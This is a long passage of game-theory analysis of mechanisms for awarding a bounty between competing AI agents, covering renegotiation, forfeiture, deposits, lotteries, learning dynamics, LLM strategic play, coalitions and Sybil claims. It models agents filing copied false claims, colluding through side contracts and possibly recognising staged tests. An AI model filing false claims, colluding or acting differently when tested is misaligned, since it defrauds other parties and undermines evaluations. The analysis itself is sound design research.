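With three or more agents, this condition is necessary, and it is also sufficient if no two agents share a favourite outcome. The condition is weaker for staged mechanisms, where some agent must still have a preference reversal between two renegotiated outcomes, but neither has to be the right outcome. Maskin and Moore show that this weaker condition is sufficient under two mild further conditions.

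With two agents, the punishment outcome that one-round mechanisms already needed must also survive bargaining. Let *p* be what the designer prescribes when agent 1 acts as if the state were *θ′* and agent 2 acts as if it were *θ*. Maskin and Moore prove that for any two states there must be a *p* such that

*u*<sub>1</sub>(*f*(*θ*), *θ*) ≥ *u*<sub>1</sub>(*r*(*p*, *θ*), *θ*)  and  *u*<sub>2</sub>(*f*(*θ′*), *θ′*) ≥ *u*<sub>2</sub>(*r*(*p*, *θ′*), *θ′*).

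The condition applies to subgame perfect equilibrium too, so adding stages doesn't get around it. It is also sufficient if the agents are risk-neutral (they care only about average amounts) and can pay each other. Bargaining then always leaves the same total to share, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium of such a game gives the same payoffs.

Renegotiation can remove a seller's reason to improve a good. Suppose a seller can spend 3 to raise a good's value to the buyer from 10 to 14. They sign a contract that sets a price just under 14 and lets the buyer refuse the good. Without renegotiation, the buyer would accept only an improved good, so the seller would improve it. With renegotiation, the buyer refuses even the improved good and then bargains the price down to 7. An unimproved good would sell for 5, so improving it would bring the seller only 2 more, less than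 the 3 it spends. Maskin and Moore prove that if both parties are risk-neutral and split gains equally, no contract lets the seller recover more than half the value it adds.

Later work on contracts often takes the same approach. Serrano's *On Watson’s Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation* (2004) gives several examples, including a 2002 paper by Segal and Whinston on hold-up and risk sharing.

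### The bounty under renegotiation

Suppose that A did the work and both agents have filed in the claim window, at a cost of 2 each. The agent that the contract asks to withdraw can sell its withdrawal to the other. A second smart contract could hold the payment and release it once the first contract has paid the bounty. If they split the gain equally, the results are:

| The contract asks | The bargain | A ends with | B ends with |
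|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | B withdraws; A collects and pays B 50 | 48 | 48 |
| **A** | A withdraws; B collects and pays A 52.50 | 45.50 | 45.50 |

The second bargain is worth slightly less because A loses 5 when B collects. B averages 46.75 by copying and 0 by staying out, so it copies. A then also averages 46.75, instead of the 98 it would get if B stayed out. With no mechanism, equal fees and a random order, A would average 45.50, so the threat of forfeiture gains A only 1.25.

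Gans and Holden's proof relied on B expecting only to lose its fee, because A would never withdraw. When the claimants can renegotiate, A still won't withdraw for nothing, but its refusal leads to a bargain instead of forfeiture.

Copying is profitable if B can expect more than about 2 percent of the gain, so the split doesn't have to be equal. If it is equal, copying stays profitable until about 96 percent of bargains fail. Blonski and Herbold (2024) point out that lawyers' and judges' fees usually rise with the number and size of the issues in dispute, which might discourage two people from haggling, but two programs could settle at almost no cost.

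The payer could also pose as B and file a false claim. Even if the contract destroys forfeited money, a payer that charges A to withdraw the claim gets about half of its money back.

Other mechanisms fare no better while both agents are risk-neutral and all payments stay between them. To see why, suppose they can replace any outcome with any other and split the gain equally. Leave out the filing fees, and suppose each agent acts as it would if it had done the work. The payer must prescribe one outcome for this conflict, and the false claimant then ends with:

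| The payer prescribes | B, if A did the work | A, if B did the work |
|---|---|---|
| A collects | 0 | 102.50 |
| Forfeiture | 50 | 50 |
| B collects | 102.50 | 0 |

(The figure is 102.50 because the owner pays the false claimant to let the owner collect instead, which saves the owner's loss of 5.) A false claimant that concedes gets 0, so neither amount may be above 0. But the two amounts in each row add up to at least 100, and making one agent pay the other doesn't change their sum, so at least one amount is always above 0. The punishment that Maskin and Moore's condition requires therefore doesn't exist.

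A weaker form of the preference reversal remains. After bargaining, each agent most prefers to collect, then forfeiture, then the other agent collecting, whoever did the work. But an owner would pay up to 52.50 to have forfeiture instead of its rival collecting, while a copier would pay only up to 50. Maskin and Moore reach a similar conclusion in their buyer and seller example, where the main difficulty is finding a punishment.

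### Selling the object afterwards

In the claim window, the agents bargain before the contract executes. They may also be able to trade afterwards, which matters more for a unique object than for cash.

Suppose a forfeited painting goes to a museum that will sell it to the highest bidder. The painting is worth 100 to its owner, who would lose a further 5 if the rival got it, so the owner will bid up to 105. If the rival values it at 60, the owner buys it back for a little over 60, and the rival gains nothing. But if the rival values it at 120, it buys the painting for about 105 and gains 15. The owner then ends with −5 whether it withdraws or refuses, so the threat of forfeiture no longer works. Resale turns the mechanism into an auction, which favours whoever would pay more. To prevent this, the designer must give the painting to someone who will never sell it to either claimant. If the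 forfeit is 100 in cash instead, a charity that receives it has no reason to sell it for less, though the charity could agree beforehand to return part of the money.

An owner may also be able to buy the object from the rival. If the rival values the painting at 60 and wins it, an equal split of the gain gives a price of 82.50. The owner then gets 17.50, more than the 0 it would get from forfeiture, so it withdraws when the contract gives it the choice. The rival can foresee this, so it files a claim. The mechanism therefore fails even if forfeiture is final, in a case where an auction would have identified the owner.

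A cash bounty is safer. After B has collected, A might pay B 2.50 to correct the record, but A would then end up with −2.50, which is still worse than forfeiture, so A refuses to withdraw. For other objects, the designer would have to block later transfers between the claimants. A registry could refuse to transfer a disputed domain name between them, but the rival might sell it through a middleman.

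### Forfeiture before anyone can bargain

Destroying the money is irreversible, but this doesn't prevent renegotiation if the agents can see it coming. Serrano makes this point about a trading opportunity that expires on a fixed date, since the parties can start bargaining well before then. The claim window has the same weakness because it leaves time for a withdrawal. Two programs can easily agree on terms within a minute, though that may be too short for two people.

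The simpler version leaves no such gap, because the contract burns the bounty as soon as it records a second claim. B loses its fee of 2 and has nothing to sell. Gans and Holden preferred a second stage, but that stage makes the bargain possible. Attaching each agent's answer to its original claim would also close the gap, if neither agent could cancel its claim or change its answer later. The payer has to accept that a single mistaken claim may then destroy the bounty, and B can still demand money before it files.

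Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, show more generally why irreversible waste is useful. They study a buyer and a seller whose contract sets a price that depends on how much each values the good. If the mechanism may never lead to an outcome that both would want to renegotiate, and bargaining takes no time, the price must be the same whatever their values are. If bargaining instead takes at least one period and delay leaves the parties worse off, the contract can use delay as a punishment, because they can't recover the lost time. It can then set any price that lies strictly between the two values and never falls when either of them rises.

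A payer could use the same idea by burning most of the bounty as soon as a second claim arrives. If the contract burned 97, only 3 would remain to bargain over, and B's half would be at most 1.50, less than its fee. The payer would have to burn the money immediately, even though the payer, A and B would all prefer a settlement.

### Punishments that bargaining cannot undo

Another solution is to make the claimants pay an outsider. Maskin and Moore show how this would help the seller who can improve a good. The seller announces whether the good is worth 14 or 10. If the seller announces 10, the buyer pays 10. If the seller announces 14, the buyer either pays 14 or challenges. A challenge cancels the trade, and the buyer pays 8 to a third party and then bargains with the seller over the good.

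- If the good is worth 14, a buyer that challenges gets it for 7 and ends with −1. It would get 0 by paying 14, so it pays.
- If the good is worth 10, a buyer that challenges gets it for 5 and ends with −3. It would get −4 by paying 14, so it challenges. The seller would then receive only 5, so it does better to announce 10.

The seller now gains 4 by improving the good at a cost of 3. The third party doesn't need to know what the good is worth, but it must actually receive the 8, and Maskin and Moore acknowledge that the parties might collude.

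For the bounty, the payer could take a deposit from each claimant when a second claim arrives. The deposit of 20 that discouraged malicious claims is too small here, because B would still make 26.75 on average, so it would have to be about 47. A must have that much available in advance, and the payer must be willing to take it from an honest owner. The payer can't be allowed to keep the deposits, because it could then file a false claim to collect A's. It must also take them immediately, because otherwise the agents would include them in their bargain.

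Lotteries can punish both agents without an outsider if the agents dislike risk. Suppose a second claim immediately triggers a coin toss, and the loser pays the winner 110. After the toss there is nothing to renegotiate, because the payment only moves money from one agent to the other. Before the toss, though, both dislike the risk. If each would give up 50 to avoid it, copying is worth less than nothing to B. Maskin and Moore prove that when two agents are risk-averse, a designer can implement a rule in stages if there is a preference reversal after bargaining and an outcome that is bad enough for both. (The proof also requires that no agent already has its favourite outcome.)

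The payer must be able to run the toss before the agents can agree to cancel it, and to make the loser pay. An agent that cares only about its average balance wouldn't mind the toss, and a company that runs thousands of agents would have little reason to fear a single loss of 110. A risk-averse claimant might also buy insurance. Oliver Hart raised this problem with Maskin and Tirole, whose *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) relies on similar lotteries. They suggest that the parties could prevent it by keeping the details of the randomising device to themselves.

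### Can a contract forbid renegotiation?

Maskin and Tirole question whether rational parties would need such devices. They defend the theory of complete contracts, which specify what should happen in every state. Critics had argued that real contracts leave gaps because nobody can describe every future state in advance. Maskin and Tirole reply that parties who can predict their possible payoffs can write the contract in terms of those payoffs. Once the state is known, a mechanism can get them to fill in the details truthfully. But as with other mechanisms, the parties might renegotiate instead of carrying out its threats.

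They see no reason in principle why the parties couldn't make the contract irrevocable, as people already do with some trusts. The parties could register the contract publicly and play the mechanism in front of an arbitrator. To discourage a secret second contract, the original contract could let either party collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of the secret one. Each party would then have a reason to reveal any secret contract, so neither would want to sign one.

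Hart pointed out a loophole in which the parties trade through a middleman, using contracts that count as new contracts rather than second ones. Maskin and Tirole answer that the original contract could include a ban on such trades that applies only after someone has departed from the expected play, so that it wouldn't block honest business. They accept that renegotiation is common in practice and say a rational theory of it is still missing.

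Maskin and Moore disagree about whether parties can commit not to renegotiate. Maskin thinks that fully rational parties ought to be able to. Hart and Moore replied to Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), where they built a model to justify the view that contracts are incomplete.

In the bounty dispute, the payer could deter side bargains with a penalty only if it could collect the penalty from anonymous claimants, which again means taking deposits. It would also need evidence of a bargain. That evidence is easy to find if A and B use a public smart contract to exchange money for a withdrawal, but there may be none if they trust each other because they expect to meet again. Boukouras argues that open court hearings make it possible to design financial claims so that hidden side contracts never arise, but a payer running an automated contract has no such hearing.

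Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, propose using smart contracts to make penalties binding. A smart contract can collect a penalty automatically, and neither the parties nor a court can in practice stop or reverse the collection. Holden and Malani see a government ban as the main obstacle but think it is unlikely. They concede that smart contracts don't solve the problem of small doubts about what the parties know.

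A smart contract can commit the payer to forfeiture if the payer can't change the program or recover the money. Without that commitment, the payer would be tempted to settle with the claimants and keep a share of the 100. But the contract doesn't stop A and B from bargaining before the program acts, and they can use a second smart contract to make their bargain as binding as the payer's threat.

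## Whether learned agents reach the equilibrium

Even if the claimants can't bargain, the claim window deters B only if A would refuse to withdraw. When this threat works, B stays away and A never has to carry it out. Subgame perfection assumes that A would still choose correctly if B did not stay away, but an agent that learned by trial and error may have had almost no practice at that choice.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. A decision that the agent never faces earns no reward, so training doesn't correct it. Suppose one training dispute in 10,000 includes a false claim, and in half of those the owner must decide whether to withdraw. The agent practises that decision once in 20,000 disputes. Meanwhile, its training for other work may change what it would decide. An agent that learns to settle customer complaints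 generously might also give way when a rival contests its bounty.

### Beliefs that experience doesn't correct

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes where such learners can end up. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. They may be wrong about what would happen at points that play doesn't reach. A Nash equilibrium is more demanding because each strategy must be a best response to the others' actual strategies.

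Suppose A would withdraw if the contract prompted it to, but B believes that A would refuse. B stays out only because of this mistaken belief, so A, the bounty's owner, collects it, and B never sees anything that contradicts the belief. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, since B would gain 48 on average by filing.

Mistaken beliefs can also do harm. If A is convinced that rivals copy every claim and never back down, it won't do the work, so it will never find out that they would have stayed away. Similarly, the buyers who always lied in Aghion and colleagues' experiment never found out what would have happened if they had told the truth.

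Agents that are willing to experiment will discover some of these mistakes. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, find that whether learners discover a false belief depends on how far they must depart from normal play to test it. Their example is the Code of Hammurabi, which settled some accusations by whether the accused survived in the river. If people believed instead that lightning struck the guilty, anyone could test the belief by committing one crime. But people learn whether the river spares the innocent only if someone commits a crime and someone else then accuses the wrong person, and even patient, rational learners may never run that test.

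B can test its belief about A much more easily. A false claim costs 2 and has an even chance of revealing A's answer. Suppose B expects 1,000 similar bounties and thinks that owners either always refuse or always withdraw. If they always withdraw, B can make 48 on each bounty, so the test is worthwhile even if B thinks there is only a one in 12,000 chance that they do. In mechanisms with more stages, some answers matter only after two or more departures from normal play, and mistaken beliefs about those answers could last much longer.

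Hadfield and Koh describe a related problem in trading algorithms. Random market movements can make aggressive trading look like a bad strategy. The algorithms then stop trying it, so they don't get the data that would correct the mistake.

### Empty threats that survive learning

Lack of practice can also preserve a threat that backward induction rules out. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or refuses, in which case both get nothing. Backward induction predicts that the second player will accept any positive offer, so the first will offer as little as possible.

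Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, simulated large populations of proposers and responders who divided a pie of 40 units. Each responder had a minimum offer it would accept. They used the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads faster the more its earnings exceed the average. Starting from an even mix of strategies, proposers settled on an offer of 9, whereas backward induction predicts an offer of 1.

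At first, enough responders refuse low offers to make such offers unprofitable, so proposers stop making them. Responders who would refuse a low offer then lose almost nothing by this habit, because they rarely receive one, so the habit persists.

Gale and colleagues then added noise by having a small share of players mistakenly learn a strategy suited to another game. Noisy proposers keep making low offers, so responders learn to accept them. Noisy responders keep refusing some offers. With equal noise on both sides, the usual offer was 7. It fell to 1 when proposers were 100 times as noisy as responders, and stayed at 9 when responders were at least ten times as noisy as proposers. Reducing both noise levels in proportion made little difference. Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier, because players take less care when little is at stake, and responders have little to lose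 when offers are low. They think play would eventually jump to the subgame perfect equilibrium, but too late to matter in an experiment.

Ponti (2000), in *Splitting the Baby in Two*, found that an empty threat can also make Glazer and Ma's mechanism fail. In the painting dispute, an owner that moves first should claim the painting, because the rival would lose 20 by claiming it too. But if rivals contest nearly every claim at first, owners may learn to give up before rivals learn to stop. Once owners give up, rivals have no claims to contest, so they no longer take the losses that would lead them to stop.

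This failure is unlikely with a fine of 1, but with a fine of 100, owners would do better to give up once rivals contested more than half of their claims. A large fine therefore makes the failure more likely, even though it is harmless in the general theory, where nobody should ever pay it. The right outcome is also stable, so a population that starts close to it will stay there.

Some one-round mechanisms have a similar weakness. Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, study one by Sjöström in which agents report their own and their neighbours' preferences. In their example, three agents divide a good, and the right division depends on the third agent's preferences, which all three report. The third agent's report affects its own share only when the other two disagree. Disagreement can leave those two with nothing,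 so they learn to avoid it. As they do, the third agent loses its reason to tell the truth, and all three can settle on a false report.

With small random mistakes, this lie is stable only if fewer than about 2.2 percent of the third agent's random reports are truthful. Evenly spread mistakes are unlikely to meet this condition, but learned agents' mistakes might, because the agents' other training could push most of those mistakes in the same direction.

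These failures depend on gradual learning, in which a small advantage produces a small change. Ponti and Cabrales also study best-reply dynamics, in which players who revise their strategy switch to the best response however small the gain. Under these dynamics, both mechanisms lead to the right outcome. Reinforcement learning is closer to gradual learning, while a model that reasons through the game before it moves is closer to best-reply dynamics.

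*Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies* (Bernergård and Mohlin, 2019) gives conditions under which gradual learning does eliminate the strategies that survive in Ponti's examples. It applies these conditions to price competition between two firms and to first-price auctions.

### Mistaken withdrawals in the claim window

Owners in the claim window could lose the ability to make a credible threat because they rarely have to carry it out. Responders in the ultimatum game keep making an empty threat for the same reason.

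Let *e* be the probability that an owner wrongly withdraws when the contract prompts it to. A false claim earns 50*e* − 2 on average, as it does against an owner that doesn't mind who collects, so copying is profitable once *e* exceeds 4 percent. Under the two-report mechanism with a fine of 1, copying becomes profitable at a lower error rate, about 2 percent.

This could start a cycle:

1. Owners refuse reliably. Copiers lose their fees and stop filing.
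2. The contract now rarely asks owners to withdraw, so training no longer corrects their answers. Other training changes those answers, and *e* rises above 4 percent.
3. A copier tries a false claim and finds that it is profitable on average. Others follow.
4. Owners now face the choice often. They lose 5 each time they wrongly withdraw, so they learn to refuse again, and copying stops being profitable.

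The correction in the last step may be slow, because a wrong answer costs the owner 5 but gives the copier 100.

Gale and colleagues' approach can show where the cycle leads. Let *z* be the share of bounties for which a copier files a false claim, and let *δ* be the rate at which random mistakes pull each side's choice toward a coin toss. Then

*de*/*dt* = *δ*(½ − *e*) − 2.5*z* · *e*(1 − *e*)

*dz*/*dt* = *δ*(½ − *z*) + (50*e* − 2) · *z*(1 − *z*).

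The 2.5 is the owner's loss of 5 multiplied by its one-half chance of being asked to withdraw. When *z* is close to zero, only the mistakes are left in the first equation, so *e* rises. In the second equation, 50*e* − 2 is the copier's average gain from a false claim.

In this model the swings get smaller until *e* settles just below 4 percent, however rare mistakes are. Copiers file on about 5 percent of bounties when *δ* is 0.01 and about 0.5 percent when *δ* is 0.001. More careful learning therefore reduces false claims but doesn't make owners more reliable, because owners get less practice as false claims become rarer. Most bounties still go to their owners, although the payer destroys many of the contested ones.

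The equations assume that both sides learn continuously, but a company might update its agents only every few months. If an update made owners more likely to withdraw, copiers that adapt within days could exploit the mistake until the next update.

### How language models play games

Language models can learn about a game from text as well as by playing it. Their training data includes economics textbooks, and many can reason before they move. Early models still did badly. Hadfield and Koh cite a test of economic reasoning in strategic settings on which GPT-4 Turbo, the top model as of 2024, scored only 33 percent better than guessing. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review, describes experiments by Guo and colleagues in which models competed in auctions and number-guessing games. GPT-4 and Claude 2 adapted to their opponents, especially when they could see earlier rounds, but no model consistently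 reached a Nash equilibrium. These models are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to current ones.

Bargaining by alternating offers is closer to a staged mechanism, because each player has to think about what the other would accept later. Hadfield and Koh report that Deng and colleagues tested language models on such bargaining in 2024 and found that the models' play broadly matched the theory. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that some agents could get much better deals than others.

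*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from different companies and generations, and also points to differences between them. Its title gives the main result. Filing a false claim is a competitive decision, so copiers that run on different models might behave alike. But an owner might treat a request to withdraw as a request to cooperate, and *e* could then vary a good deal between companies' models.

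A model can also fail to act on information it has. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) attributes this to broken links between models' observations, beliefs and actions. If those links can break, A might recognise that it would lose 5 by withdrawing and withdraw anyway. The experiments look for information about an opponent's strategy and the game's equilibrium in the internal activity of three open-weight models, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss 20B. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may have less trouble.

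Some equilibria require players to randomise, as in the one where a buyer lies about 3 percent of the time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests language models on a version of matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses. It cites a 2026 paper by Jang, Lee and Kim, whose title states that instruction-tuned models "cannot sample from distributions they can describe". The claim window doesn't need the agents to randomise, because the contract chooses which agent to ask.

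Wording can also affect how agents behave. *LLMs4All* describes bargaining and negotiation experiments that emphasise the role of communication style, and *Do Language Models Mix?* cites a 2025 paper by Brucks and Toubia on how prompt structure can distort a model's answers. A contract that asked A to "withdraw to avoid a conflict" might lead to more withdrawals than one that listed the amounts at stake. B might also send A messages to persuade it to withdraw.

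A search of preprints turned up no experiment in which language models play Moore and Repullo's mechanism or any mechanism for Solomon's dilemma. The payer can't infer from results in other games whether *e* is above or below 4 percent, and so would have to measure it.

### Better reasoning and doubts about the other side

A model that reasons well doesn't need practice to choose correctly. If A knows it would lose 5 by withdrawing, it can refuse the first time it faces the choice. B can make the same calculation and stay out without testing A.

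Self-confirming equilibrium doesn't assume that players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to predict moves they have never seen, as Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine add this kind of reasoning. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes a broader case for optimism. "Zero-shot" in its title means without examples or extra training for the task.

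In the claim window, though, B has to know how A ranks the outcomes, which is hard to tell with a learned agent, and be confident that A will act on that ranking. B stays out only if it is at least 96 percent sure that A will refuse. A strong model may know that other models make mistakes and see reasons for doubt that a simpler agent would miss. If B overestimates *e*, it will file a claim that it expects to be profitable, but A will usually refuse and lose the bounty.

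A strong copier is also better at finding weak owners. Suppose one owner in ten runs on a model that withdraws 20 percent of the time, and the others never do. The average *e* is 2 percent, so a copier that can't tell the owners apart loses 1 on average per false claim. A copier that can recognise the weaker model makes 8 on average per false claim against it. The payer therefore needs every common type of owner to be reliable, because a low average *e* doesn't deter a copier that can choose its targets.

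Economists don't yet have a settled way to predict how learned agents will behave. The open problems in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, include which equilibrium concepts to use for interactions between AIs and how to model the limits of their reasoning. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* notes that some work covers agents who reason only to a limited depth, or whose choices don't follow from fixed preferences. There is still no systematic theory for the second kind.

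### Relying less on the owner's answer

A developer could stage false claims during training to give its agents the practice they lack. Work by Abada and Lambin, cited by Hadfield and Koh, suggests that forcing pricing algorithms to keep experimenting moves prices toward the competitive level.

The developer could also measure *e* directly. If an agent refused in all 74 of 74 independent staged disputes, the developer could be 95 percent confident that *e* was below 4 percent. The developer would have to repeat the test after every update and with different wordings, and the agent might still recognise that it was being tested.

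Some markets work well even when the traders have little skill. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes an experiment by Gode and Sunder in which computer traders bid at random but could not trade at a loss. In a double auction, where buyers and sellers both submit prices, these traders achieved nearly the same efficiency as human traders, but random traders without that restriction did not.

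The claim window works only with much less error. If owners answered at random, a false claim would earn 23 on average. Deposits can offset this gain. With a deposit of 20, copying is profitable only if *e* exceeds 44 percent. With a deposit above 23, copying loses money even if owners answer at random, and with one above 48, it loses money even if they always withdraw.

Ponti repairs Glazer and Ma's mechanism by changing what happens when both agents claim the painting. A lottery picks one of them to buy it for 80, and the other pays nothing. If each is equally likely to be picked, a contested claim is worth 10 on average to the owner and −10 to the rival. An owner that moves first therefore no longer risks a loss by claiming, and Ponti proves that gradual learners always reach the right outcome if every strategy is present at the start. The price must still lie between the two agents' values,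 so the repaired mechanism can't work for a cash bounty.

For cash, the one-round version, which destroys the bounty as soon as two agents claim it, doesn't rely on an answer that A hasn't practised. A only chooses whether to file, and it practises that choice every time it earns a bounty. Once A reliably files, B loses 2 by filing and learns to stay out. Even gradual learners should therefore reach the equilibrium, though a single mistaken claim still destroys the bounty.

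## Claimants that coordinate, copy themselves or commit in advance

Even if training makes every owner reliable, claimants may still act together. Subgame perfection rules out only deviations by one player at a time, so it can't show whether a mechanism would survive an agreement among several.

### Agreements that hold without a contract

Game theorists have two main ways to allow for groups. A strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, is a set of strategies *s* from which no group can deviate so that all its members gain. For every group *C* and every joint change of strategy *s′<sub>C</sub>*, at least one member *i* must have

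*u<sub>i</sub>*(*s*) ≥ *u<sub>i</sub>*(*s′<sub>C</sub>*, *s*<sub>−*C*</sub>),

where *s*<sub>−*C*</sub> stands for the unchanged strategies of everyone else.

This is a demanding test. Suppose that A has missed its chance to claim, and that two copiers, B and C, compete for its bounty of 100. The contract pays whoever attaches the higher fee and tosses a coin if the fees are equal. Each copier can pay 2 or 10. The table gives B's result first:

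| | C pays 2 | C pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **B pays 2** | 48, 48 | −2, 90 |
| **B pays 10** | 90, −2 | 40, 40 |

Each copier does better by paying 10 whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium gives them 40 each. Both would gain if they switched together to paying 2, so this equilibrium is not strong, and the game has no strong equilibrium.

But if B and C agreed to pay 2, each would be tempted to break the agreement to collect 90. Moreno and Wooders (1996) object to strong equilibrium because it counts a group's deviation even if some members would then break from it. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a weaker test for players who can talk freely but can't make binding commitments. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller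 group within the deviating group would want to make a further self-enforcing deviation. Paying 10 each passes this test. Some games with three players have no coalition-proof equilibrium either, as *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) notes.

Neither test rules out a shared lie under the naive rule, which fines A and B 10 for contradicting each other. When both falsely name B, B already has its best outcome, so no joint change could benefit them both. Both the lie and the truth are strong equilibria.

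### What a designer can implement against groups

Maskin monotonicity is still necessary for implementation when groups can deviate. In *Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, Maskin (1978) also proved that a rule satisfying the no-veto-power condition cannot be implemented in strong equilibrium if there are at least three outcomes and the agents might rank them in any order.

The proof uses a cycle. Suppose that three agents rank outcomes *a*, *b* and *c* as follows:

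- Agent 1: *a*, *b*, *c*
- Agent 2: *c*, *a*, *b*
- Agent 3: *b*, *c*, *a*

If the equilibrium outcome is *a*, agents 2 and 3 would both prefer *c*. They must be unable to bring about *c* together, so agent 1 must have a strategy that blocks *c* on its own. Now suppose that agents 2 and 3 rank *c* first and agent 1 ranks it last. The no-veto-power condition makes *c* a right outcome, but agent 1 would block it. The same argument works if the equilibrium outcome is *b* or *c*.

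This result doesn't rule out the ownership rule, because bounty claimants can't have just any preferences. Maskin also gives a mechanism that suits ownership better, in which everyone names an outcome and a fixed status quo results unless they all agree. For the bounty, the payer could ask A, B and C who did the work. If they all name the same agent, that agent gets the bounty. Otherwise the payer destroys the bounty and fines each of them 1.

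Suppose A did the work and all three claimants name A. B and C can't gain by lying together, because A would still name itself and B and C would each lose 1. Discussion even helps here. If each agent names itself, all three end with −1, and neither B nor C can do better by switching alone, because the other still disagrees. This is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because B and C would both save their fines by switching to A together. The only strong equilibrium is for everyone to name A. However, every claimant has a veto, so one mistaken or malicious claimant can destroy the bounty.

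Keiding and Peleg find that the conditions for coalition-proof implementation are weaker than those for strong equilibrium, and quite weak overall. Staged mechanisms can also do well against groups. Baliga and Brusco (2000), in *Collusion, renegotiation and implementation*, study agents who can coordinate their messages and also trade afterwards. With two agents, coordination adds no further difficulty, because renegotiation already leaves no outcome that both could improve on. With three or more, their mechanism works roughly like this:

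1. The agents announce the state in turn. If they all agree, the designer carries out the right outcome.
2. If an agent contradicts the first announcement, another agent, the test agent, chooses between two options that it would rank differently in the two announced states.
3. If the choice supports the challenger, the challenger very probably receives everything. Otherwise an outsider very probably does.
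4. The first agent bets on the test agent's choice, and this bet mostly decides who receives everything. That stops the challenger and the test agent from staging a false challenge and sharing the proceeds.

The result doesn't cover the bounty as it stands. It assumes that agents care only about what they themselves receive, that their preferences over it change with the state, and that they can't sign contracts that reward particular messages. Baliga and Brusco justify the last assumption by supposing that the designer controls the courts and can declare such contracts void. They concede that implementation is much harder otherwise, since the outsider could pay someone to start a dispute. Two programs could enforce such a contract without a court by writing it as a smart contract.

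Contracts signed beforehand can make an outcome stable even if it is wrong. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (2026) lets agents agree on payments before they vote. If each agent can veto outcomes it dislikes, a strong equilibrium always exists that leaves nobody worse off than the status quo. In the bounty dispute, though, such payments include money that A might give B to drop its claim.

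The payer may not know which claimants are working together. Guo and Yannelis (2021) treat this as a separate problem, in which the agents know which groups can form but the designer may not.

### Several false claimants, or one with several names

Suppose that B files three copied claims from different addresses. If the claim window simply asked one claimant at random to withdraw and then paid one of the others at random, B would withdraw whenever asked, and one of its two remaining claims would then collect two-thirds of the time. B would win half the time overall and earn 44 on average after paying fees of 6.

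Gans and Holden close this gap with repeated random selection:

1. If there are more than two claimants, the contract selects about half of them at random and asks each to withdraw.
2. If any of them refuses, the contract destroys the bounty or sends it to a third party.
3. If they all withdraw, the contract removes them and repeats the procedure with the rest.

When two claimants remain, the contract can run the ordinary claim window. With A and three false claimants, we can solve the procedure by working backward from the end. If A is one of the last two and the contract prompts it to withdraw, it refuses, as before. In the first round, the contract selects two of the four claimants. If A is one of them, it also refuses to withdraw, because withdrawing could only help a false claimant collect.

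No false claimant can therefore win while A is in the pool. Each loses its fee of 2 whether it withdraws or refuses, and one copier behind all three claims loses 6. Working together doesn't help, so none of them files. If they file anyway and always withdraw, the results are:

| What happens | Probability | Who gets the bounty |
|---|---|---|
| The contract selects A in the first round | 1/2 | Nobody |
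| It selects A in the second round | 1/4 | Nobody |
| It never selects A | 1/4 | A |

More false claims make A's position worse, because A collects only if it is the last claimant left. With 99 false claims, that happens at most about 1 time in 100.

The outcome depends on A being present to refuse. If A misses the window, B can withdraw two of its claims and collect with the third, which leaves it with 94. Separate copiers would need an agreement to do the same, since a copier gains nothing by withdrawing in a stranger's favour. B needs only one false claim when A is absent, so it has reason to file more only if the extra claims help keep A out, perhaps by clogging the network. Ten claims would cost 20, so to be profitable they would have to make A miss more than 20 percent of windows.

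Gans and Holden suggest charging for each round if the procedure takes too long. A would usually pay for only about two rounds, because it has an even chance of being selected in each. A copier would pay for every claim it still had in the pool.

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one participant poses as several. Lotteries are especially vulnerable. If the payer drew the winner at random, B would earn 48 on average with one claim and about 74 with six. In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) consider a single good whose value to each bidder is private. They prove that the second-price auction is the only mechanism that always allocates the good, treats bidders alike, makes honest bidding best whatever the others do, and gives nobody a reason to add a false bidder.

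Their proof counts what false bidders would add. Suppose that one bidder values the good at *u* and all the others value it at *v*, which is lower. If the high bidder doesn't always win, a false bidder that bids *v* gives it another chance. With *n* low bidders, including the false one, this is worth at least

(*u* − *v*)(1 − *x*)/*n*,

where *x* is the high bidder's own chance of winning. To remove the temptation at every step, the mechanism would have to give the high bidder at least the sum of these amounts. But 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, and no bidder can gain more than *u*. So *x* must come arbitrarily close to 1 as the number of bidders grows, and the rest of the proof extends this to small auctions.

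A second-price auction would give the bounty to the claimant who values it most, which isn't the payer's aim. The repeated procedure avoids the theorem because it sometimes gives the bounty to nobody, and because A cares who else collects. Pan and colleagues also find that more procedures are possible if adding a false name only has to leave a bidder worse off on average. One of their examples is a lottery when there are few bidders and an auction when there are many.

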